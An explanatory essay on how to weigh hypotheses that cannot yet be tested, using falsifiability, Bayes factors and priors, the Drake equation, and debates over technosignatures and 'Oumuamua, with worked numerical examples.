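# How to judge speculative hypotheses that cannot yet be tested, and which observations would confirm or rule them out

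## What it means for a claim to be untestable for now

Scientists sometimes take seriously a claim that no observation now available could settle. A physicist may propose a particle that no existing detector can register. A cosmologist may argue that space extends far beyond the region whose light has had time to reach Earth, and that conditions there are quite different. An astronomer may suggest that a small body crossing the Solar System is artificial. These claims are still true or false, because they describe definite states of affairs. Philosophers of science, statisticians and astronomers have developed ways to estimate the probability of such claims, decide whether they are worth anyone's time, and state in advance what would count for or against them.

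Many of the hardest cases come from the search for technosignatures, which are observable signs of technology made by beings not from Earth, such as an artificial object or a narrowband radio signal (one that occupies a very thin slice of the radio spectrum). The same discussions often include interstellar objects, which are bodies passing through the Solar System that formed around another star. The first three found were 1I/'Oumuamua in 2017, 2I/Borisov in 2019 and 3I/ATLAS in 2025.

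Nobody has yet confirmed a technosignature. The neutrino is probably the best example of a claim that began as untestable and ended up in the textbooks.

### A particle that nobody could detect

When an atomic nucleus undergoes beta decay, it emits an electron and loses a fixed amount of energy. If nothing else left the nucleus, the electron should have nearly the same energy every time, but physicists in the 1920s measured a continuous spread of energies, so some energy seemed to be missing. In his *Open letter to the group of radioactive people* (December 1930), Wolfgang Pauli offered colleagues at a meeting in Tübingen a "desperate remedy". He suggested that the nucleus might also emit a very light, electrically neutral particle, and that the energies of the two particles always add up to the same total. He called this particle, now known as the neutrino, a neutron.

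Pauli did not dare publish his remedy. He admitted that it looked almost improbable, since somebody would probably have seen such particles long ago if they existed. He asked the experimenters how likely they were to find evidence of such a particle if it passed through matter as easily as a gamma ray, or perhaps ten times more easily.

That guess was far too low. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Frederick Reines* explains that neutrinos pass through matter with hardly any interactions. Reines and his partner Clyde Cowan detected them in 1956 using a nuclear reactor, which did not exist in 1930. Pauli wrote to the two men, "Everything comes to him who knows how to wait," according to CERN's *Pauli's Neutrino letter*.

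### Three questions that debates run together

Pauli's claim was admissible, in the sense that it was definite enough for science to work with, because he gave the particle a charge, a spin, an upper limit on its mass and a role in beta decay. He seems to have doubted that it was true, or at least he said so. It was still worth working on. Pauli wrote "nothing ventured, nothing gained", and argued that the trouble with beta decay was serious enough that one should discuss every way out.

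Many disputes over speculative science arise when people confuse whether a hypothesis is well supported with whether it is worth investigating. An astronomer might say that a strange object deserves a closer look, and a colleague might reply that there is no good evidence that it is artificial. Even if the colleague is right, the object may still deserve a closer look.

Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, adopt the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. To accept a theory is to hold that the evidence permits treating it as true. To pursue it is to make it precise, draw out its consequences and test them, which does not require thinking it true or even likely. For example, physicists study the Ising model, a drastically simplified picture of a magnet, while knowing that no real magnet is like that. Evidence still bears on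 pursuit, as Duerr and Fischer grant, because researchers would rather work on ideas that succeed, but their standards for starting work are looser than their standards for belief.

A claim can also be testable in the future but not worth pursuing. In *Beyond Falsifiability*, Carroll (2018) imagines a theory identical to Einstein's general relativity, except that gravity becomes repulsive in 2100. The theory is definite, all the evidence for general relativity supports it equally, and anyone alive in 2100 can test it. But the extra clause complicates the theory and explains nothing, which makes it very improbable, so no sensible physicist would work on it.

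### Falsifiability and its two limits

The philosopher Karl Popper gave the best-known answer to the question of admissibility. He proposed that a theory is scientific if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. General relativity implied that starlight bends near the Sun by a definite amount, different from the amount Newton's mechanics implied, so Arthur Eddington's eclipse observations of 1919 could have contradicted it. Popper thought that no observation could contradict Freud's psychoanalysis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts an example in which one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dives in to save it. A Freudian can explain the drowning by repression and the rescue by sublimation, but could have predicted neither.

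Popper held that investigators must agree before a test which observations would refute the theory, a rule quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. He thought unfalsifiable claims could be useful and that some become testable later, though people often cite him as if he considered them meaningless. Copernicus's Sun-centred universe, for example, at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it, but later astronomers found ways to test it.

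Falsifiability works well for claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan would refute. It works poorly for claims that something exists somewhere, and most claims about extraterrestrial life have that form. One clear signal would verify the claim that there is a transmitter somewhere in the Galaxy, but no number of silent stars would refute it, because there would always be other places to look. Popper therefore put bare existence claims outside empirical science, but he allowed that such a claim can become testable once a theory specifies what to look for. For instance, chemists searched for element 72 (hafnium) without success until Niels Bohr deduced several of its properties from his theory of the atom. Similarly, no observation could refute the bare claim that there is an undiscovered neutral particle, but Pauli tied his particle to beta decay, so experimenters knew to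 set up beside the strongest source of beta decays they could get, which by the 1950s was a reactor.

The other limit, which was recognized before Popper proposed his criterion, is that nobody ever tests a hypothesis alone. The French physicist Duhem pointed this out in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. To derive a prediction from a hypothesis, a physicist has to add assumptions about the instruments and the surroundings, as well as much accepted theory. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or something added to it is wrong, but the experiment does not identify which. Newton held that light consists of tiny projectiles, which implied that it travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water. Some physicists concluded that light does not consist of projectiles. Duhem replied that the result refuted only Newton's system as a whole, which also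 included assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the projectiles, and that physicists who cared enough could have built a projectile theory that agreed with Foucault's result.

When Uranus strayed from the orbit predicted by Newton's mechanics, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, calculated where an eighth would have to be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which turned out not to exist. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts, the explanation had to wait for Einstein. Popper's answer to Duhem was that scientists may rescue a theory with an extra assumption if it leads to new predictions that could fail, and that otherwise the rescue is *ad hoc*. This is a sound rule of conduct, but it does not identify which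 assumptions are true, since the Vulcan hypothesis satisfied it as well as the Neptune hypothesis did.

Pauli's own doubt about the neutrino fits the pattern Duhem described. The neutrino's existence implies that "somebody would have seen it by now" only with an added assumption about how easily it passes through matter, and that assumption was false.

### Why the observation is missing

A claim can be untestable for different reasons. Sometimes the necessary instrument does not exist yet, as was once true for the neutrino. Sometimes the evidence is no longer available. 'Oumuamua was already leaving the solar system when astronomers discovered it, so they have only the measurements they made before it faded from view. And sometimes the problem is the claim itself, because its defenders have framed it so that any result fits.

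Šekrst (2026), in *Astrobiology and the Transformation of Scientific Epistemology*, distinguishes claims that are untestable in principle from claims that suffer from what she calls "unfalsifiability through inaccessibility". Her example is the claim that life exists in the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. A probe that found nothing would not refute this claim, since organisms might live at depths it never reached or have a chemistry its instruments could not recognize. The example combines two obstacles, because the ice limits access to the ocean and the claim does not specify where in the ocean life exists. Better probes would overcome only the first. But Europa is finite, so a long enough search could rule out nearly all the places where life might be, which no one can promise for the Galaxy.

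Šekrst's example of vanishing evidence is the Viking mission of 1976. Its Labeled Release experiment on Martian soil gave results consistent with metabolism. Viking's other instruments found no organic compounds, and most scientists came to accept a chemical explanation, though Gilbert Levin, who led the experiment, never did. Later missions may have carried microbes to Mars, so Šekrst suggests that Viking may have been the only chance to study pristine samples. That may be too pessimistic, since landers have touched only a few spots on Mars, but researchers who misread an observation cannot always repeat it.

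A claim that fits any result is not just untestable for now, because no telescope or spacecraft could test it. The zoo hypothesis, on which extraterrestrials know about Earth and deliberately hide from us, may be such a claim, because it predicts an empty sky. Often, though, the problem lies more in how people defend a claim than in the claim itself. Popper thought that Marxism began as a testable theory and lost that status when its followers explained away each failed prediction. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum objected that Popper had misjudged Freud, who had explicitly stated that phobias in people with normal sexual lives would refute his account of anxiety. It therefore helps to ask a claim's defenders what they would give up, and on what evidence, before calling the claim unfalsifiable.

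Carroll sorts theories into five groups by how testable they are: those that no imaginable observation could contradict, those with tests we can imagine but never carry out, those with tests that physics allows but that are hopelessly impractical, those that are testable over only part of their range, and those with a definitive test that someone can do. He puts the multiverse, the idea that conditions differ greatly in regions too distant for us ever to see, in the second group. But one version of it is partly testable. If other "bubble" universes formed often enough, some would have struck ours and left circular marks in the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmologists have looked for these marks and used the results to limit how often such bubbles can form.

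Critics of the multiverse argue that science has to account for what we observe, so regions nobody can ever observe should play no part in it. Carroll answers that something unobservable may still change the best explanation of what we do observe. He thinks a theory has no content about the world only if no imaginable observation could contradict it. Any other theory might be true, even if it is hard to find out. He seems right about that, but we still need to estimate how probable such a theory is.

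### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence. In the form that Carroll gives, the probability of a theory T after some data D have come in is

P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D),

where P(T) is the prior, the probability given to the theory before considering the data, and P(D | T) is the probability of getting those data if the theory is true. P(D) is the overall probability of the data, averaged over all the theories in play, and it is usually the hard part to work out. Write the rule once for each of two rival theories, divide one line by the other, and P(D) cancels:

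posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor.

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radio telescope picks up a narrowband signal while pointing at a star. Before any checks, an astronomer puts the odds that it comes from a transmitter near the star rather than human interference at 1 to 10,000. Then the signal disappears whenever the telescope points away and returns whenever it points back. A transmitter would produce that pattern 90 per cent of the time, and interference would produce it 0.9 per cent of the time. The Bayes factor is 100, so the posterior odds are 1 to 100. The observation is strong evidence for a transmitter, but the chance that the signal came from one is still only about 1 per cent, and most astronomers would want to observe the star again.

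If every available observation is equally probable under both hypotheses, every Bayes factor is 1 and the odds do not change. A claim that is untestable for now therefore keeps its prior probability. Being unable to check the claim does not reduce that probability to zero, nor does being unable to rule it out raise it to 50%.

The odds form also helps explain a kind of criticism that people often mistake for refutation. In 2020 astronomers reported phosphine, a gas that on Earth can be a sign of life, in the clouds of Venus. Critics answered that the signal might be sulfur dioxide or an instrumental artifact. Šekrst, using a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock, observes that this undercuts the evidence without rebutting the claim. The criticism moves the Bayes factor back towards 1. If the critics are right, life on Venus is about as probable as it was before the report.

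Two things in the radio example are questionable. First, it allows for only two explanations, and there may be an unconceived alternative, one that nobody has thought of yet. Carroll's version of the rule has room for a catch-all, "some theory we haven't thought of yet", but nobody can calculate how probable the evidence would be under a theory without content. Second, the result depends on the starting odds. An astronomer who had started at 1 to 100 would think a transmitter as likely as not after the same observation.

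## How probable a claim is before any test

The astronomer in the radio example began with odds of 1 to 10,000 that a narrowband signal came from a transmitter near the star. The figure was arbitrary, but an observatory could get one like it from its own records. Suppose its telescope has flagged 9,998 earlier candidates and every one turned out to be interference. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases. After s successes in n similar trials, the probability that the next one succeeds is

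(s + 1) / (n + 2),

which here comes to 1 in 10,000. A prior of this kind rests on a base rate, the frequency of an outcome in similar cases.

The hard part is deciding which cases are similar. If 9,900 of the earlier candidates failed a simple check that today's signal has passed, only 98 cases are left to compare it with, and the prior rises to 1 in 100. The astronomer has then already used the check, so it cannot count again as evidence.

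There is also no base rate to use when no similar cases have been observed. Laplace's rule then (n = 0) gives a probability of one half, but only because it assumes at the outset that every frequency from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Applied to the first interstellar object ever seen, the rule would give an even chance that it was artificial, which is not a reasonable conclusion.

### Added assumptions and arbitrary suspects

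When there are no past cases to count, researchers usually split a claim into parts and estimate the probability of each. The probability that two parts are both true is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Adding a part can therefore lower the claim's probability but never raise it.

The Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb has suggested that 'Oumuamua was a thin craft pushed by sunlight. For that to be true, another civilisation must have arisen, it must have built such craft, and one of them must have passed near Earth just when telescopes were good enough to notice. If the chances are 1 in 10 for the first step, 1 in 100 for the second given the first, and 1 in 1,000 for the third given the second (invented numbers again), the prior is one in a million. According to Arbital's *Extraordinary claims*, a claim can be extraordinary because it includes precise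 details that have no support yet or because it breaks a deep regularity of nature, but not because it has important consequences or few believers.

This method is easy to abuse, because anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps. Rival claims have to be split up in the same way. Loeb, in *On the Possibility of an Artificial Origin for 'Oumuamua*, points out that the proposed natural explanations, such as an iceberg of pure hydrogen or a porous cloud of dust, all involve objects that nobody had seen before. That is a fair objection to each explanation, but a much weaker one to the broader claim that 'Oumuamua was a natural body of some kind, which does not depend on any one of them.

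A related error is to single out one hypothesis from many without evidence, which writers on reasoning call privileging the hypothesis. Suppose any of 1,000 painters could have made a museum's unsigned painting, and a curator with nothing to go on names one of them. The museum might then spend a year testing whether that painter did it, and come to think of the question as roughly open. But the odds started at 1 to 999. Evidence 111 times more probable if the curator is right would only bring them to 1 to 9, and a further factor of 9 would make them even. Most of the evidence is needed just to make the painter a serious candidate, and the curator had none. In astronomy, the same error happens when somebody finds an odd measurement, thinks of aliens, and from then on treats aliens as one of two candidates.

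### Sagan's maxim

Carl Sagan popularised the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in *Broca's Brain* (1979). Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, traces the idea through Laplace to eighteenth-century arguments about miracles, above all David Hume's. Deming complains that Sagan never defined "extraordinary" and that people now use the saying to dismiss work that is merely new. In 2007, for example, a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid struck North America 12,900 years ago and set off a sudden cooling. They cited sediment layers rich in iridium and tiny glass spheres, but critics still called the idea an extraordinary claim.

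Under Bayes' rule, a claim is extraordinary to the extent that its prior odds are low, and evidence is extraordinary to the extent that its Bayes factor is high. To bring a claim with prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 up to even odds, the evidence must be a million times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. So Deming is right that there are not two kinds of evidence. But like Hume, he reserves the word "extraordinary" for claims that a huge body of observation contradicts, which seems too narrow. No body of observation contradicts the curator's guess about the painting, yet its prior is 1 in 1,000. Novelty alone does not make a claim improbable. The impact hypothesis did not start with very low odds, because comets and asteroids do hit the Earth.

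Ordinary testimony can have a very large Bayes factor, so the maxim doesn't demand laboratory proof. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *strong evidence is common*, gives the example of someone who tells you that they can juggle. Most people can't juggle, but the statement is strong evidence because people who can't juggle rarely say they can.

Laplace illustrated extraordinary events with an urn that holds a million balls, one black and the rest white. If a witness who is right 99 per cent of the time reports drawing the black ball, the odds are still about 10,000 to 1 against the report being true. The witness would say "black" 1 per cent of the time when the ball was white, so the Bayes factor is only 99. If the balls are numbered instead, and the same witness reports drawing ball 483,912, the prior is again one in a million. But a mistaken witness could have named any of a million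 numbers, and would name this one only about once in a hundred million draws. The Bayes factor is therefore close to 100 million, and the report is 99 per cent likely to be true. The two draws are equally improbable, but the second report is more credible because people would make it far less often when it was false.

The economist Robin Hanson argued that someone's making a claim is itself evidence for it, often strong evidence, because people seldom make such claims for no reason. His *A Model of Extraordinary Claims* applies the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to cases where people too easily claim more than their evidence supports. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky held that the maxim applies wherever the prior is very low. In Hanson's model, a person warning of a coming disaster gains both from being accurate and from getting attention. Listeners should discount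 the warning for two reasons: attention rewards exaggeration, and bigger disasters are rarer. Hanson thought the first correction was larger in practice, but admitted that he had not shown it. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, Yudkowsky's concern is about the prior odds, and Hanson's is mostly about the Bayes factor.

The philosopher David Thorstad later applied the maxim to Hanson. Hanson reckons that at least a thousand reports of unidentified flying objects are both dramatic and hard to explain, and gives substantial weight to some of them being real devices. Thorstad (2023), in *Epistemics*, objects that Hanson offers no real argument against the usual explanation, which is that the observers were mistaken. The strength of the evidence depends on how many striking reports people would have made by mistake if there were no devices. If more than 100,000 sightings would include a thousand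 such reports anyway, the thousand are not evidence of devices.

### Multiplying best guesses

Splitting a claim into parts has a further trap, and the best-known case is the estimate of how many civilisations share our Galaxy. The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote the number of detectable ones as a product of seven factors:

N = R* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R* is the number of stars that form per year, f_p the fraction of stars with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets in each such system. Of those planets, f_l is the fraction on which life begins, f_i the fraction of these on which intelligence develops, and f_c the fraction of intelligent civilisations that we could detect. L is the number of years a civilisation stays detectable. People usually put in a best guess for each factor and multiply. The answer is often large, which makes it puzzling that we have not detected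 any other civilisations. This puzzle is known as the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the best guesses create the puzzle.

In a toy example, Sandberg and colleagues multiply nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. Each factor is known only to lie between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. Using the best guess of 0.1 for each factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of it being empty would be about 4 in 10^44. When they instead drew each factor at random from its range and repeated the calculation many times, the galaxy was empty 21.45 per cent of the time.

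For a single star the two methods give the same result, since the average of the random products is also one in a billion. They give different results for the galaxy because all its stars share the same unknown factors, so one tiny factor lowers the chance of a civilisation at all 100 billion stars at once. The average of 100 civilisations comes largely from a minority of draws that give very high numbers. Half the draws give fewer than about nine civilisations, and roughly a quarter give less than one.

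Sandberg and colleagues gave each factor in the real Drake equation a range. L, for example, runs from 100 years to 10 billion, with each power of ten equally likely. The widest range by far belongs to f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Nobody knows how the first self-copying molecules formed, and if they had to come together by chance, the rate falls exponentially with the size of the molecule. The paper therefore centres the rate on one origin of life per planet but gives it a standard deviation of 50 powers of ten. The resulting N has a mean of 27 million and a median of 0.32. The chance that N is below 1, which they take as the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy, is 52 per cent. The chance that we are alone in the observable universe is about 38 per cent. As a check, they recombined the values that earlier writers had published for each factor, which gave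 30 per cent for the Galaxy and 10 per cent for the observable universe.

The result depends almost entirely on f_l, the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts. If f_l is set to 1 and the other ranges are kept, the chance of being alone in the Galaxy drops to around 10 per cent by a rough calculation. The chance of being alone in the observable universe drops to zero, because that would require an N below one in 10 billion, and the other six factors at their lowest still give one in 100,000. The 38 per cent chance of being alone in the observable universe comes from the nearly half of the distribution in which life hardly ever starts. Someone who thinks that chemistry has unknown shortcuts to life could reasonably choose a much narrower range for f_l. Life's early appearance on Earth seems to support this, though we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life had appeared.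 Whatever range is chosen, a best guess of 100 civilisations does not justify confidence that there is at least one.

Sandberg and colleagues then calculated that finding nobody at 1,000 sampled stars raises the probability that we are alone in the Galaxy only from 52 to 53 per cent. If civilisations commonly spread through the Galaxy, the absence of settlers here raises it to 99.6 per cent. The silence also lowers f_l much more than L, because f_l is the most uncertain factor. By their estimates, it is therefore only weak evidence that civilisations are short-lived.

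### Flat priors and low ones

Astronomers who look for technosignatures disagree about which prior probabilities to use. Wright (2021), in *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, describes Loeb and the philosopher Clément Vidal as having "very flat priors", meaning that they spread their probability widely rather than concentrating it near zero. Loeb has also objected to assigning priors at all. In Scientific American's *How to Approach the Problem of 'Oumuamua*, he says he declined to put a number on the chance that the object was artificial because a prior is prejudice shaped by experience, and people who always expect the future to resemble the past will miss discoveries.

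Vidal (2013), in *The Beginning and the End*, objects to the rule that a phenomenon counts as natural until somebody proves otherwise. He calls this "naturality-of-the-gaps" and compares it to assuming that the Earth is the centre of the universe until proven wrong. Astronomers who follow the rule replace each failed natural explanation with another natural one and never test whether the phenomenon is artificial. He would have them consider both hypotheses from the start.

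This is reasonable advice about what to investigate, but it does not make the two hypotheses equally probable. A flat prior is not necessarily neutral, because a prior that is flat under one description of the possibilities is uneven under another. An even split between natural and artificial gives aliens a probability of one half, while an even split among asteroid, comet, nitrogen iceberg, dust cloud and spacecraft gives them one fifth. The same problem arises with f_l, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, there is a 99 per cent chance that life begins on more than one habitable planet in a hundred. If every power of ten from 10^-200 up to 1 is equally likely, the chance is 1 per cent.

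Wright's own priors are low, but he revises them. For example, he still thinks it improbable that an earlier technological species lived on Earth, but his probability is "no longer very close to zero". He also quotes a 1982 petition signed by Sagan and 72 other scientists, some of whom expected the search to fail: "No *a priori* arguments on this subject can be compelling". That sentence is a good defence of searching, but it is too strong if it means that arguments made in advance are uninformative, because we can use them to work out how good a candidate signal has to be.

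The debate about 'Oumuamua involves the same disagreement. *SETI in 2022* (Wright, Huston and colleagues, 2024) summarises two replies to Loeb. Lineweaver argued that the verdict depends strongly on one's priors, and that the right priors treat extraterrestrial life as unlikely. Zuckerman argued that nobody would have had a plausible motive to send such a probe, so the object must have been natural. Motive is one of the factors in the product, and Zuckerman sets it close to zero, though it is hard to see how anyone could know that.

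### One in 100 million at Alpha Centauri

Loeb has himself published a very low prior. In *The Copernican Principle Rules Out BLC1 as a Technological Radio Signal*, Siraj and Loeb (2021) estimate the chance that the nearest star system hosts a civilisation now transmitting by radio, and use the estimate to dismiss a candidate signal from that direction. They rely on the Copernican principle, which says that we should not assume, without evidence, that we live in a special place or time. They treat the history of technology on Earth as one random draw from the histories of all Earth-like planets around Sun-like stars.

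The draw supplies two facts: radio technology took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and it has lasted 132 years so far. Earth may have been quick or slow, so they choose a random percentile for it and work out what the average waiting time would then be. For the lifetime they use a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If we are looking at a random moment of the radio era, there is an even chance that it will last at least as long again as it has already, and smaller chances that it will last many times longer. The probability that a star has a transmitter switched on today is then

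P = (1 − e^(−T/t)) × (d/T) × n,

where T is the time the star's planets have had (at most 5.5 billion years, after which a star like the Sun overheats an Earth), t is the average waiting time, d is how long transmitters last on average, and n is the number of Earth-like planets per star. The first bracket is the chance that a transmitter ever appears, and d/T is the chance that we catch it running. Ten million random runs gave a median of 3 in 100 million. Only about a fifth of stars are young enough to count, which brings the figure to roughly 1 in 100 million. As Siraj and Loeb note, this is about what one gets by dividing the age of our technology by the age of the Sun.

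As in the toy example, the chance that a particular star has a transmitter is the average over all the runs, not the median. A few runs in which transmitters last for millions of years pull the average up. A rough calculation from Sandberg and colleagues' formula puts it some tens of times higher than the median, which would still leave Alpha Centauri below one in a million. Doubt about the origin of life would only halve the figure, because their range for f_l averages one half.

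A low prior does not "rule out" a hypothesis, despite the paper's title. At prior odds of 1 to 100 million, the evidence would need a Bayes factor of 100 million to make a transmitter as likely as not. A signal that carried a long, readable message would easily exceed that, but a merely puzzling signal would not.

The Copernican estimate concerns active radio transmitters, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Loeb's openness about interstellar objects, which could be relics. While 3I/ATLAS was crossing the inner Solar System in 2025, he gave it a 30 to 40 per cent chance of not having "a fully natural origin", as Futurism's *Alien Space Cowboys* reports. The Copernican estimate is so low mainly because our radio era is so short, which implies that few transmitters are on at any moment. Siraj and Loeb say this argument largely doesn't apply to debris and other relics of dead civilisations,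 since they could last far longer. A probe that drifts for a billion years lasts several million times as long as our radio era has so far. Siraj and Loeb add that a few very advanced civilisations could have produced most of the debris, and that self-copying machines could have multiplied it.

Loeb's two numbers do not contradict each other, but neither supports the other. The prior for an interstellar object is the share of artificial bodies among all interstellar bodies of that size, and planetary systems eject comets and asteroids in enormous numbers. The Copernican paper does not estimate that share. A 35 per cent chance is odds of about 1 to 2. To reach those odds for 3I/ATLAS, the evidence would need a Bayes factor of roughly 500 if the share is 1 in 1,000, and more than 50 million if it is 1 in 100 million. Loeb's two attitudes to priors are harder to reconcile than his two numbers.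 If he dismisses a prior as prejudice for 'Oumuamua, he cannot use one to decide the Alpha Centauri case in advance.

### When the prior is uncertain by many powers of ten

One response to such ignorance is to average over the possible priors. Suppose a reader thinks the prior could be anything from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 100, with each power of ten equally likely. The average is about 1 in 1,800, far above the one in a million at the middle of the range, because the top of the range contributes nearly all of it. Lowering the upper limit to 1 in 1,000 cuts the average about ninefold, while lowering the bottom by another ten powers of ten only roughly halves it. The average therefore depends almost entirely on the reader's choice of upper limit, for which there is the least evidence.

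It is usually better for researchers to leave the prior to their readers. They can report the Bayes factor, which comes from the evidence, and with it the prior that a reader would need in order to accept the conclusion:

prior odds needed = posterior odds wanted / Bayes factor.

| Bayes factor of the evidence | Prior needed for an even chance | Prior needed for 95 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 6 |
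| 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 500 |
| 1 million | about 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 100 million | about 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 5 million |

Someone reporting the radio signal, whose Bayes factor was 100, could write that anyone who gave a transmitter odds of less than 1 to 100 beforehand should still consider interference more likely. Readers with different priors could all accept that statement and apply it to their own.

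They would still have to agree on the Bayes factor. That is manageable for the radio signal, because engineers know how interference behaves and how a distant transmitter's signal would change as a telescope moves on and off its star. For an odd-looking object from another star, someone has to estimate how probable its features would be if aliens had built it, which means guessing what aliens would want to build.

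## Why a deliberate cause can explain almost anything

Most hypotheses limit what can happen. Pauli's neutrino had to carry off exactly the energy that was missing from beta decay, and an asteroid has to move, spin and reflect light as rock does. The hypothesis that someone did something on purpose sets no such limits until it specifies what that person wants and can do. A farmer's wishes could explain why a boulder is in the middle of a field, and a change of mind could explain why it is gone the next day. We at least know roughly what farmers want and how much they can lift, but we don't know either of these things about extraterrestrials.

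Kipping and Wright (2023), in *Deconstructing Alien Hunting*, identify three difficulties that this ignorance creates for a search for extraterrestrial life. Sufficiently advanced aliens could account for any observation, from the most distant galaxies to a door that swings at night ("unbounded explanatory capacity"). Sufficiently elusive aliens could account for any failure to find them ("unbounded avoidance capacity"). And searchers who try to infer the existence of aliens by eliminating every natural cause can eliminate only the causes they know about ("incomplete natural understanding").

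### When a result teaches nothing

Kipping and Wright treat a search as a test that gives a positive or negative result for each target, such as a star. The true positive probability (TPP) is the chance that the test detects the phenomenon in a target that has it. The confounding positive probability (CPP) is the chance that something else produces a positive, whether or not the phenomenon is there.

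They compare two hypotheses: that the phenomenon occurs in some fraction f of targets, and that it never occurs. If it never occurs, the chance of a positive is CPP. If it does occur, the chance rises by (1 − CPP) × f × TPP. Nobody knows f, so they treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which makes it one half on average. Dividing the second chance by the first gives the Bayes factor of a single positive result:

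K = 1 + (TPP/2)(1/CPP − 1).

For a single negative result the Bayes factor is 1 − TPP/2.

In the radio example, a TPP of 0.9 and a CPP of 0.009 give a K of about 51. The earlier figure of 100 was for the hypothesis that one particular star has a transmitter. K is lower for the hypothesis that some stars have transmitters, because the observed star might lack one even if others have them.

| TPP | CPP | Bayes factor of a positive | Bayes factor of a negative |
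|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 | 51 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | (never happens) |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.995 |
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

If CPP is 1, everything tests positive, so K is 1. If TPP is 0, the test cannot detect the phenomenon, and K is again 1. Kipping and Wright call such experiments "impotent" because the odds stay the same whatever the data. They add that people who are already certain of the answer should not bother with experiments either, since no realistic result could change their minds.

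An average of one half for f is a very generous assumption. Someone who expects one star in a million to have a transmitter should replace the half with a millionth. The positive result that gave a K of 51 then gives 1.0001, because it is almost certainly interference. But in the two impotent cases, K is exactly 1 whatever one expects f to be.

### Experiments A, B and C

Kipping and Wright consider three ways of defining a positive result. In Experiment A, searchers record a positive whenever aliens could explain the data. Aliens could explain any data, so every target is positive whether or not aliens exist. CPP is therefore 1, and the experiment cannot show whether aliens exist.

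Looking for negatives instead doesn't help, because a lander that finds no organisms in Martian soil, or a probe that finds none in Europa's ocean, may have looked in the wrong place. If there is no limit to how well aliens can hide, TPP is 0. Assuming some limit would allow a higher value, such as 0.01, but Kipping and Wright argue that any such figure depends on assumptions about what aliens are like and how they behave, and nobody can check those assumptions before finding aliens.

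In Experiment B, searchers record a positive only if the data are inconsistent with every lifeless process and with everything that Earth's own life does or makes. Leaving aside the supernatural, only aliens could cause a genuine positive. But nobody has a complete list of lifeless processes, and the undiscovered ones would produce false positives at an unknown rate, so CPP has no definite value. Averaging over all its possible values would not solve this, because there is no reason to think them equally likely, and the history of false alarms suggests that high values are common. In a big enough survey, some measurements will also look improbable on any natural account just by chance, and an explanation that no observation could rule out then becomes more tempting.

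In Experiment C, searchers record a positive when the data are inconsistent with every *known* process of those kinds. They can model known processes and test their instruments, so TPP and CPP have definite values and K is meaningful. However, a positive no longer implies aliens, because an undiscovered natural process would also produce one. Kipping and Wright derive how improbable such a process must be before anyone can claim to have found aliens.

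Even Experiment C has to measure CPP, which is how often witnesses report strange craft when there are none. An investigator would have to put witnesses somewhere that certainly has no strange craft. If the visitors are supposed to be everywhere, often present and able to do almost anything, there is no such place unless the investigator assumes from the start that the visitors do not exist.

Kipping and Wright prefer Experiment C, but they accept that looking for what aliens would do can work if the imagined aliens have well-defined limits. People in another field have long asked whether anyone can justify such limits.

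### What the designer wanted

In *Intelligent Design and Probability Reasoning*, the philosopher Elliott Sober makes two points about arguments that living things are too well made to have arisen without a designer. First, a hypothesis can make an observation very improbable without being improbable itself. The probability of being dealt any particular bridge hand in a fair deal is about 1 in 635 billion, yet nobody who picks up thirteen cards concludes that the dealer cheated. Second, evidence is comparative, in that an observation favours one hypothesis over another. An argument for design therefore needs to show not only that blind processes would rarely produce an eye, but also how probable the eye would be if someone had designed it.

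Sober (2018) argues in *The Design Argument* that the probability of an observation under design depends on what the designer wanted and was able to do. A designer who wanted animals to see would probably give them eyes, but one who wanted them to find their way by smell would not. Advocates could stipulate a designer who wanted exactly the eyes that exist, which would make the observation certain, but their opponents could just as easily stipulate that exactly the right mutations happened to occur. Sober therefore requires that assumptions about the designer have some support other than the feature they are meant to explain. Without that support, the evidence has no definite probability under design.

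This rule also counts against some critics of design. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould pointed to the panda's "thumb", an enlarged wrist bone used to strip bamboo, as something no sensible designer would have made. Sober objects that Gould, too, assumes he knows what the designer wanted.

Archaeologists often infer deliberate causes, and they have the independent knowledge to do so. When they find a chipped flint, they already know that people lived in the region, had hands of a certain size and strength, and needed to cut meat and hides. They can watch modern toolmakers strike flakes from flint and compare the scars. They can also count how often natural knocks leave similar scars on flints from riverbeds where nobody lived. In Kipping and Wright's terms, they can measure both TPP and CPP.

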